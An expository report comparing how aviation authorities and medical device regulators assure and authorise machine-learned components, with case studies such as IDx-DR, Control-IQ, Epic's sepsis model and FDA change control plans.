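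The draft also introduces a "net safety benefit". If a developer shows that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set minimum. A traffic detector for small aircraft might qualify if their pilots otherwise rely on looking out of the window. The idea has merit, because refusing an imperfect detector also leads to deaths. But the developer needs evidence of the benefit before approval. One source is "shadow operations", in which the system runs in service without influencing the flight. These can show which aircraft the detector would have found, but not whether pilots who relied on it would look out of the window less.

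In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

### The rules in late 2026

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It wrote the proposal, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A system may not continue learning in service, so developers have to retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

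EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 that would connect this framework to the rules for each aviation domain, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them and the second proposal was still to come. Until the rules exist, EASA can apply the concept paper to individual projects through certification review items, documents that record how an applicant will deal with a particular issue.

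The joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is also unfinished. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. Once the standard is published, authorities will still have to accept it as a way of meeting their rules.

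The August 2025 draft standard covers only supervised models that stay fixed after training. It leaves out human factors and information security, both of which EASA includes. On board aircraft, the draft has the same level C ceiling as EASA's Issue 02. For air traffic software on the ground, it allows assurance level 2, on a scale where 1 is the strictest, while Issue 02 excludes both 1 and 2. A supplier of air traffic systems could therefore follow the draft in full and still exceed EASA's initial limit.

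In August 2024, the FAA published a 31-page roadmap, which AINonline's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) describes as an approach to integrating AI safely. Slides from the FAA (2024) list the roadmap's principles, which include using as much existing regulation as possible and distinguishing learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI is fixed before it enters service, so an authority can approve it like any other fixed design. Learning AI keeps changing, so the version in service may no longer be the one the authority examined.

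The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of systems that use it "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This is compatible with using existing regulation if the safety targets stay the same and only the evidence for meeting them changes. What that evidence should be is still a research question. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, describes uncertainty about how to use these technologies and certify them with confidence.

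### What has been approved or tried

The project closest to approval was an AI-based system that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the system could be certified early in 2026. CAPA mentions continuous safety assessment in service but gives no assurance level. Whether EASA granted the certificate remains unconfirmed. AVweb's report on EASA's AI conference in September 2026 mentions demonstrations and ten finalists in a competition, but no certified cockpit system.

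The other examples are studies:

| System | Status | Assurance level | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic detection | EASA project, outcome unconfirmed | Not stated by CAPA | Continuous assessment planned for service |
| Runway-sign classifier | Research design | C | Two dissimilar networks |
| Helicopter weight estimator | Research implementation | C, assumed by the researchers | Test errors, range proof and bit-for-bit comparison |

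Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues first designed the runway-sign classifier for level D. In 2023 they published a version for level C that runs two different networks side by side. ARP4754 permits this approach by letting engineers give independent items a lower level than the function they share. However, EASA's Issue 02 rules out such reductions for items inside a machine learning component. This caution is reasonable because two networks can learn the same mistake from similar pictures. To use this design, a developer would have to measure how often both networks misread the same sign.

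EASA has also tested parts of its guidance through use cases, including visual landing guidance with the company Daedalean and automatic taxiing with Boeing. These exercises show whether developers can work with the objectives, but they do not count as approval of the systems.

### Can a good process replace evidence about the function?

Aviation has long accepted software on evidence of careful development instead of a measured failure rate, and its safety record suggests that this approach has worked well. Supporters of learning assurance want to extend it to neural networks. In their slides, SAE and EUROCAE describe objectives that become stricter with severity, a ban on learning in service and a ceiling at level C, and they call this approach incremental and cautious. The case for learning assurance is stronger because test results mean little without a sound process. If test pictures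 leaked into the training data, a result of 99 percent accuracy could be worthless, and the leak would be detectable only from the data records.

In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses and wants AI to meet the same standards as every other system in civil aviation. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly all large neural networks, because nobody can trace their weights to requirements. The pilots have a point about the precedent of ordinary software, though. A good process works there partly because reviewers read and understand the product at every step. With a network, they can review everything around the weights but not the weights themselves.

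Suppose two teams use the same data, code and plan, but start training from different random weights. Their networks may get the same test score and still give different answers in rare conditions missing from the test set. The two teams' process records would be equally good, so an auditor would need further evidence about the networks' behaviour to tell which one is safer.

EASA's definition of learning assurance includes such evidence, because it requires the component to meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and to cope with new data. The practical disagreement is about how much evidence a developer must supply, which depends on the assurance level. For a level C function, the allowed failure rate is about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 300 helicopters, each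 flying 1,000 hours a year, could collect those hours in one year of shadow operations if someone could establish the right answer each time.

The helicopter study is still far from this, because it sets no limit on the large errors that could suppress a terrain alert. Even if none of the 2,110 test samples had contained such an error, they would only support the claim that such errors occur in fewer than about one in 700 take-offs. The rest of the safety argument would have to come from other parts of the warning system or from much more data, not from a better-documented training process.

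At level C, authorities can realistically ask developers for both kinds of evidence, and they should insist on both. The same calculation gives 30 million failure-free hours for level B and three billion for level A. Conventional software does not have those hours either, but reviewers can read its code. EASA and the standards committee are right to stop at level C until someone finds a substitute for reading the code.

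## How medical devices with learned components are authorised

Medical device regulators already authorise learned components in large numbers, whereas no approval has yet been confirmed in aviation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 entries on the version last updated on 4 September 2026. New entries rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and about three quarters of all entries are in radiology.

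### Intended use, risk class and the US routes

A manufacturer starts by stating the device's intended use, meaning who will use it, on which patients and for what decision. The same network can need very different evidence depending on this statement. For example, a network that detects blocked arteries in brain scans might only move suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a missed blockage delays the patient's care. If the network's output alone determines who goes to a stroke centre, a patient whose blockage is missed may go without treatment.

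US law sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Class II devices often have to meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class and novelty together determine the route to market:

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer has to show | Entries on the FDA list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to that earlier device, called the predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) |
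| De Novo | The device is new but of low to moderate risk | Controls can give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Evidence of its own safety and effectiveness | 21 (1.3%) |

A De Novo grant creates a new device type, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. In 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery. By mid-2026, manufacturers had obtained 85 further clearances under the same product code. The evidence and special controls that the FDA settled on for the first product therefore influenced dozens of others.

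Performance can decline along a chain of predicates even when every product is acceptably close to the one before it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a product can be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent. If the first product finds 90 percent of cases, the fifth one after it may find only 80 percent. An auditor should therefore compare a new product with the first in the chain as well as with its predicate. For some AI devices, that first product contained no AI, according to earlier research that Alshahrani cites.

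The FDA counts authorisations, so a product with three authorised versions appears three times in its list. Alshahrani estimates that the list contains 1,195 different devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging systems, in which the learned component may do no more than reduce noise. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms.

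### What clinical evidence supported these devices

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents for 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 55.9 percent of the devices, stated that there was none for 24.1 percent, and gave no information either way for the rest. Of the 505 studies reported, only 12 were randomised trials, and more than half had no description of their design. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

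An earlier review of 691 devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, had similar results. It found six randomised trials, and study details for 53.3 percent of the devices. The median sample size, where available, was 300.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found far less evidence. They could link only 34 devices to registered clinical trials, and only three of those trials had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The gap between 505 studies and 34 trials comes mostly from differing definitions. A manufacturer that runs its network on stored scans has done a clinical performance study in Windecker's sense, but need not register a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues also found the trials through identifiers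 in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary left out.

It is also debatable whether every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. Showing that a device finds a disease may be enough if doctors already know that treating the disease early prevents blindness. Accuracy proves much less when nobody knows whether a warning changes what the staff do, which is common because most imaging products advise a doctor. Yet *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that, of 717 radiology devices with submission documents, only 56 had been tested with a human in the loop and only 33 prospectively. For the others, the public record contains little information about what happens when a radiologist disagrees with the software.

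*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives recall rates of 2.6 percent for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8 percent for devices without one. The difference may have other causes, because products that include hardware had a much higher recall rate than pure software. The estimates that adjust for such differences are very uncertain.

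### What a submission contains

The parts of a typical submission fit the three decision stages reasonably well:

| Decision stage | Documents | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem definition | Intended use, risk management file | Whether the listed harms include wrong answers of each kind, for each group of patients |
| Modelling | Description of the data, the labels and the model | Whether the patients in the data resemble the intended ones, and whether the test hospitals supplied any training data |
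| Algorithm choice | Software records, decision threshold, release version | Whether the version on sale is the version that the manufacturer tested |
| All three together | Performance and usability testing | Whether the whole device, in the hands of its intended users, meets the stated targets |

Manufacturers usually build the risk management file according to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, they first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. They then check whether these controls have created new risks, and keep the file up to date once the product is on sale.

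In a hypothetical case, a network screens 100,000 people with diabetes for eye disease. Of these, 10,000 have the disease, and the network misses 13 percent of them, or 1,300 people. If one in 100 of those missed loses some vision before the next yearly screening, the misses harm 13 people. If screening instead takes place every two years and the chance of losing vision between screenings doubles, the number rises to 26, even though the network is unchanged. The risk file should therefore include the screening interval as well as the network's accuracy.

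ISO 14971 contains no limits for acceptable risk, unlike aviation's table of severities and probabilities. Each manufacturer sets its own, so two could judge those 13 people differently and both follow the standard. An auditor has to ask where the limits came from and whether the manufacturer wrote them down before it knew the test results.

Manufacturers follow IEC 62304 for the software. Like the aviation software standard, it covers the program code but not whether the network learned from the right patients. The FDA tried to close this gap in January 2025 with a draft guidance document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft covers the whole life of a device and recommends what a submission should contain about the data, the model, its validation and its monitoring in service. Its appendices give advice on usability testing and an example of a model card,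 a short public summary of what a model does and how well it performs.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA had put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency moved it to its top priorities for fiscal 2027 on 1 October 2026. The FDA therefore aims to publish the final version by the end of September 2027, but has not committed to doing so. Even the final version would be non-binding.

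Reviewers can ask for such evidence without it. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2026 that developers must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in that population. Outsiders can seldom verify that a manufacturer has done so, because few summaries report results by age or sex.

### IDx-DR, a diagnosis without a doctor

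In April 2018, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, became the first device that the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It lets primary care clinics screen for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Treatment works well if it starts early, but many people with diabetes do not have the regular eye examinations they should.

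A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be screened again in 12 months. If the pictures are too poor, the software prompts the staff member to take new ones.

The system does this with several learned components. One set checks image quality. Separate detectors then look for the signs an eye doctor would, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned algorithm combines their outputs into the final result. The lesion detectors belong to modelling, because they describe the state of the retina, and the cut-off for "more than mild" belongs to the problem definition. If the system misses a patient, an engineer can check whether a detector failed to detect the bleeding or the combining algorithm gave it too little weight.

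The FDA's decision nevertheless rested mainly on a trial of the whole system, which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers had fixed the software beforehand, and the people taking the photographs had no previous experience and only a few hours of training. An independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses using wider photographs and a cross-sectional scan of the retina, so these diagnoses drew on more information than the device had.

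Both the device and the reading centre reached a result for 819 people:

| | Disease, according to the reading centre | No such disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device: see a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Device: screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The device found 173 of the 198 sick patients, a raw sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It cleared 89.5 percent of the healthy patients, which is its raw specificity. The researchers had deliberately recruited extra patients at high risk, and after correcting for this they reported a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. Both exceed the thresholds set before the trial, 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity.

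The margin for sensitivity is thin. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity could well be below the 85 percent threshold. With the same measured sensitivity, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease, instead of 198, to put the whole interval above 85 percent. An auditor should ask whether a threshold applies to the measured value or to the lower end of the interval, because meeting it at the lower end is a much stronger claim.

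The device also gave no result for 33 people whose eyes the reading centre could grade. A clinic can send them to a specialist, which is safe but adds to the specialists' work. The share of referred people who have the disease also depends on how common it is among the clinic's patients. In the trial, 73 percent of the people the device referred had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, this would fall to about 51 percent in a clinic where only 10 percent of patients have it.

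Missing one sick patient in eight looks more reasonable when compared with what would happen without the device, though it would be an enormous failure rate in aviation. If, to use invented figures, specialists find 95 percent of the cases they examine but only half of patients ever see one, they find 47.5 percent of all cases. Retinopathy also develops slowly, so yearly screening gives the device another chance to catch a case it missed, but this helps less if it misses the same unusual eye every year.

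### Insulin dosing, authorised in three parts

People with type 1 diabetes have to dose their own insulin. Too little damages the body over time, and too much can kill within hours. An automated system measures glucose every few minutes, calculates a dose and delivers it. In 2016, the FDA approved the first such system that adjusted insulin automatically, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, as a single product through premarket approval. In 2018 and 2019, it used three De Novo grants to create a separate class II device type for each part:

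| Part | FDA device type | Role in the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitor (2018) | Estimates the present state |
| Controller | Interoperable automated glycemic controller (2019) | Predicts glucose and chooses the dose |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled infusion pump (2019) | Carries out the dose |

A manufacturer can now improve one part without resubmitting the others, and patients can combine parts from different companies. The rules apply whether or not a part contains a learned component.

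The sensor rule sets unusually specific accuracy limits for a medical regulation. Across the whole measuring range, more than 87 percent of readings must be within 20 percent of the true blood glucose. When the sensor reads below 70 milligrams per decilitre, which is dangerously low, more than 85 percent of readings must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the true value. These limits apply to the lower 95 percent confidence bound, so a manufacturer whose sensor only narrowly meets them has to test more. The sensor must also never read below 70 in the study when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70, because these errors would lead to exactly the wrong treatment.

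Dividing the system in this way means that somebody has to check how an acceptable error in one part affects the next. Say a patient's true glucose is 160 and the sensor reads 192, which is 20 percent too high. The target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. A controller that trusts the reading gives

$$\frac{192 - 110}{50} = 1.64 \text{ units}$$

The full calculated correction lowers true glucose by 82, to 78, which is close to the dangerous range, even though the sensor was within its limits. Tandem's Control-IQ, the first controller authorised under the new type, gives only 60 percent of the calculated correction, so glucose would fall to about 111 instead. The controller is cautious because of sensor error, and an auditor who reads only the controller's file may not see why. Controller manufacturers therefore have to specify which sensors and pumps their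 product may work with and show that the combination is safe.

The controller rule sets no numerical target for glucose, but it requires clinical data that the FDA finds appropriate for the intended use. For Control-IQ, Sue Brown and colleagues ran a six-month randomised trial with 168 patients, published in 2019. Patients who used the system increased their time in the target range from 61 to 71 percent, while the control group stayed at 59 percent. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Unlike most of the studies behind the FDA's list, this trial tested the complete decision, including patients' overrides of the system.

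### The Epic sepsis model, outside device review

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and every hour of delay in treatment can matter. Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, gave its hospital customers a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from the patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had not reviewed it as a device.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold that the hospital used, the model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported to its customers.

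A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, examined whether the model detected sepsis before doctors did. The model's area under the curve was 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. It had apparently learned to use the tests and treatments that doctors order, which are part of the record. This is a shortcut like the hospital labels on X-rays, and it makes the model least useful before doctors suspect sepsis, which is when staff need it.

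The fault began in the problem definition. The model's developers relied partly on billing codes to determine which patients had sepsis, but these codes record what the hospital charged for, not when the patient became ill. An auditor could have found this by asking who could come to harm even if the model predicted its target perfectly. The answer would have included any patient whose doctors recognised the sepsis late.

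In 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The new version used a more common definition of sepsis onset and relied less on doctors' orders, and Epic recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients before use. Local training can correct for differences between hospitals, but it also means that they no longer run the same model. A good result in Michigan is then weak evidence that the model works at a small hospital in Texas, and each hospital has to do part of the manufacturer's job. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. Small hospitals with no data scientists would still need someone else to test their models.

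A law exempts some decision-support software from being classed as a medical device. To qualify, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the software must not analyse medical images or patterns of signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently rather than rely on it blindly.

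The FDA revised its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It now intends not to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate. The 2022 version named software that alerts staff to sepsis as an example of a device and treated urgent decisions as a reason for review. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA has removed its discussion of urgency and of people's tendency to trust automated advice. But another legal summary, Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, still tells developers to expect device review for software that issues time-critical directives. A developer of a sepsis alert would be unwise to rely on either summary without asking the FDA.

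Epic's original model would have trouble with the first and last conditions. A single blood pressure reading counts as ordinary medical information, but repeated measurements can count as a pattern, and the model recalculated its score throughout the patient's stay. A nurse who sees a high score also can't easily work out what produced it. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* notes that the FDA tests learned and handwritten software the same way, by asking whether the professional can understand the basis of the recommendation.

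None of these conditions concerns accuracy. A score that misses two thirds of sepsis cases can be exempt if its reasoning is transparent, while an opaque score needs review even if it finds nearly all of them. The exemption relies on professionals to catch errors by checking the software's reasoning, but a doctor can't catch a missed case this way because the software raised no alert to check. The FDA has reviewed this kind of product, granting De Novo authorisation to another sepsis predictor, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024.

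### Europe and the AI Act

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a medical device declares that the device meets the Medical Devices Regulation and puts a CE mark on it, usually without approval from an authority like the FDA. For all but the lowest risk class, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to examine devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation.

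Europe has a separate classification rule for software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. This rule moves much diagnostic software out of the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own devices. Europe also makes it harder than the United States does to rely on another manufacturer's product. A manufacturer may use clinical data from an equivalent device only if it has sufficient access to the data on that device, and a competitor is unlikely to share a description of its network.

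Outsiders can't easily check how European authorisation works in practice. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no public list of AI-enabled devices like the FDA's, so nobody can repeat the American studies of the evidence for these devices there.

The EU AI Act adds a second set of requirements for high-risk systems, on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A medical device counts as high-risk if it contains AI as a safety component, or is itself an AI system, and needs a notified body. The Act treats aircraft differently:

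| | Medical devices | Civil aviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place in the Act's list of product laws (Annex I) | Section A | Section B |
| How the requirements apply | Directly, alongside medical device law | Indirectly: the EU takes them into account when it writes aviation rules |
| Who examines the product | A notified body | The aviation authority |
| Date | 2 August 2028 | Depends on the aviation rules |

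The device industry wanted the same treatment as aviation. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to move the products in Section A to Section B, a change that IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* calls a major restructuring. The final compromise in May left medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. However, the manufacturers' deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Some medical uses of AI, such as emergency triage, also appear in Annex III, a separate list of high-risk uses with a deadline of 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

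Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, sees little difference for developers, because Section B would have imposed the same requirements through medical device law. The AI Act also provides for a single integrated assessment, so manufacturers should not need two. The difference is greater for notified bodies, which may need a new designation under the Act. Team-NB warns that legislators let almost two years pass without preparing for this. If too few bodies are designated by August 2028, manufacturers could be unable to get finished devices assessed.

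The AI Act's text on data and oversight will apply directly to a tumour detector, while a runway detector will be subject to the rules EASA derives from it. EASA can tie those requirements to software levels and flight hours, but a notified body has to work out for itself how a general requirement for "accuracy" applies to a device for which missing one case in eight may be acceptable.

### Clinical thresholds and development assurance

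People who compare the two industries often say that medicine relies on clinical performance against a stated threshold, while aviation relies on how carefully a component was developed. IDx-DR and the glucose sensor fit this description well, since each had to meet a numerical threshold fixed in advance. An auditor could check the result without understanding the network.

The FDA's list as a whole fits it less well. A quarter of the devices that Windecker and colleagues examined were explicitly reported to have had no clinical performance study, and nearly all the devices were cleared by comparison with a predicate, a comparison that need not involve a fixed threshold. Some of these devices may not have needed a clinical study. For example, a manufacturer can scan a test object to measure whether a scanner's software removes noise. But for many devices, outsiders can see neither a strong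 clinical result nor the development records that an aviation authority would examine.

The contrast with aviation is also only partial. Device manufacturers have to run a quality system and follow a software process. In aviation, the developers of ACAS X spent years on simulations and flight tests, and the helicopter weight network had to keep its average error below a stated threshold.

The FDA seems to want performance to remain central to how it evaluates devices, even those that use generative AI, whose possible inputs nobody can list. FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on such devices on 18 August 2026. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to evaluate them somewhat as hospitals evaluate new doctors. Benchmark tests would first assess a device's knowledge and safety behaviour. The manufacturer would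 then confirm its performance under clinical conditions, using anything from stored patient data to a prospective study. The discussion paper does not commit the FDA to this approach. A device that passes an examination written for doctors may also still fail in ways that doctors do not.

The failure rates that the two industries can tolerate explain the contrast better than their habits do. A trial with 198 sick patients can measure a miss rate of one in eight fairly well. No trial can do this for aviation's rarest failures, so aviation has to rely on the development process.

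Medicine, like aviation, relies on engineering safeguards when the harm is rare and severe, as it is in insulin dosing. In the Control-IQ trial, 112 patients used the insulin-dosing system for six months, a total of 56 patient-years, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. By the rule of three, this supports only the claim that such episodes happen less than once in about 19 patient-years. At that limit, 100,000 users could still have more than 5,000 episodes a year. The trial showed convincingly that the system improves average blood sugar control, but the FDA and patients depend on dose limits, fault detection in the pump and carefully developed software for confidence that it will not give a fatal overdose.

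## Changes and monitoring after approval

All the evidence in a certification file or a device submission concerns one version of the product, so approval applies to that version. The helicopter weight network's 2,110 test samples tested one set of weights, and the IDx-DR trial tested software that the developers had locked beforehand. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on planned updates, traditional validation assumes that a system stays the same for its whole life. In practice, manufacturers fix faults, hospitals buy new scanners and airlines fly to new airports.

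When something changes, an auditor has to work out how much of the old evidence still holds. The three stages give a first answer:

| Change | Stage it reopens | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New patients, users or operating conditions | Problem definition | Hazard analysis, costs of errors and user training, then data and tests for the new conditions | Checks of the code and its running time |
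| New scanner, camera or sensor | Modelling | Data from the new source, calibration, and error rates for each source | Most of the hazard analysis |
| Retraining | Modelling for a network that estimates a state, algorithm choice for one that outputs an action | Every test and proof of the network's behaviour | Requirements, and the code if the network's design is the same |
| New compiler, processor or number format | Algorithm choice | Comparison with the trained model, running time and overflow proof | Hazard analysis and data records |

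Even a small edit can require revisiting the problem definition. For example, lowering a detector's alert threshold may take one line in a settings file, but it changes how many false alarms the developers accept for each missed case.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance, together with the device. The manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan and can later make them without another submission. The FDA explains what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025 with the same three parts:

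- The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. It states whether software or people will make each change, how often, and whether every device will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out the method for each change under four headings: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It fixes the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the results.
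- The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect each other and what they add up to.

A table links each planned change to the methods that will support it, which gives an auditor some of the traceability that trained weights lack. The protocol may also specify a trigger for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, and criteria for returning to the previous version.

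*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) sorts the permitted changes into inputs, the model, and slight adaptations of the intended use. These groups match the three stages well. The last group is narrower than it sounds, because every change must stay within the device's intended use and generally also within its indications (the conditions and patients it is for). For instance, a manufacturer may plan to improve performance for a subgroup of the original patients once it has more data on them.

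The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions could move to new smartphones without a new submission if their cameras met the plan's specifications. The manufacturer would need a new submission to use heat-sensing cameras, which the plan did not mention, or to offer the software directly to patients. Making a planned change in an unplanned way is also a deviation. For example, a manufacturer would need a new submission if it retrained software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but had to use a different reference standard for the right answers. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from the plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

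### Retraining for a new scanner

One of the FDA's examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows retraining and new X-ray machines. Suppose that the original version finds 90 percent of misplaced tubes, and that the plan accepts a loss of at most 3 percentage points. After retraining with images from a new machine, the lower 95 percent confidence limit for sensitivity must therefore be above 87 percent. (The numbers are invented.) The retrained version gives these results:

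| Test images | Misplaced tubes found | Sensitivity | Lower limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New machine | 364 of 400 | 91.0% | 88.6% | Pass |
| Old machines | 352 of 400 | 88.0% | 85.3% | Fail |
| All images together | 716 of 800 | 89.5% | 87.7% | Pass |

Retraining has improved results on the new machine but worsened them on the old ones, which the combined figure does not show. If the plan sets a criterion for each kind of machine, the manufacturer cannot release this version to everyone. If the plan already provided for local versions, the manufacturer could still release it to hospitals with the new machine. The result also depends on the number of test images. If this version had found 91 of 100 tubes on the new machine, the lower limit would be 86.3 percent and the test would fail.

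Small losses can also add up from one update to the next, as they can along a chain of predicates. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the one it replaces. The law limits a similar accumulation between products by requiring a competitor that uses the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version from before any planned changes. But once the FDA has cleared a modified version in a later submission, that version can also serve as a predicate.

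Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the protocol required a comparison with the earlier version in each subgroup. These conditions are sensible, but they show that the update is at least as good as what the FDA accepted before, so any weakness in the original targets remains.

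Oversight is harder when a language model grades a device's answers and the manufacturer uses those grades to choose which update to release. The manufacturer may then be selecting for the grader's preferences rather than for better answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such graders. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests after a change, but it does not specify what evidence is needed when a language model selected the change. The article proposes an independent clinical evaluation under the plan's protocol. That seems the minimum, since repeating the benchmark with the same grader would repeat the grader's mistakes.

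### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent) had a change control plan. Of those 28, fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. These counts do not show which changes the plans allow or how many updates followed. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified only six authorised devices with reported model retraining.

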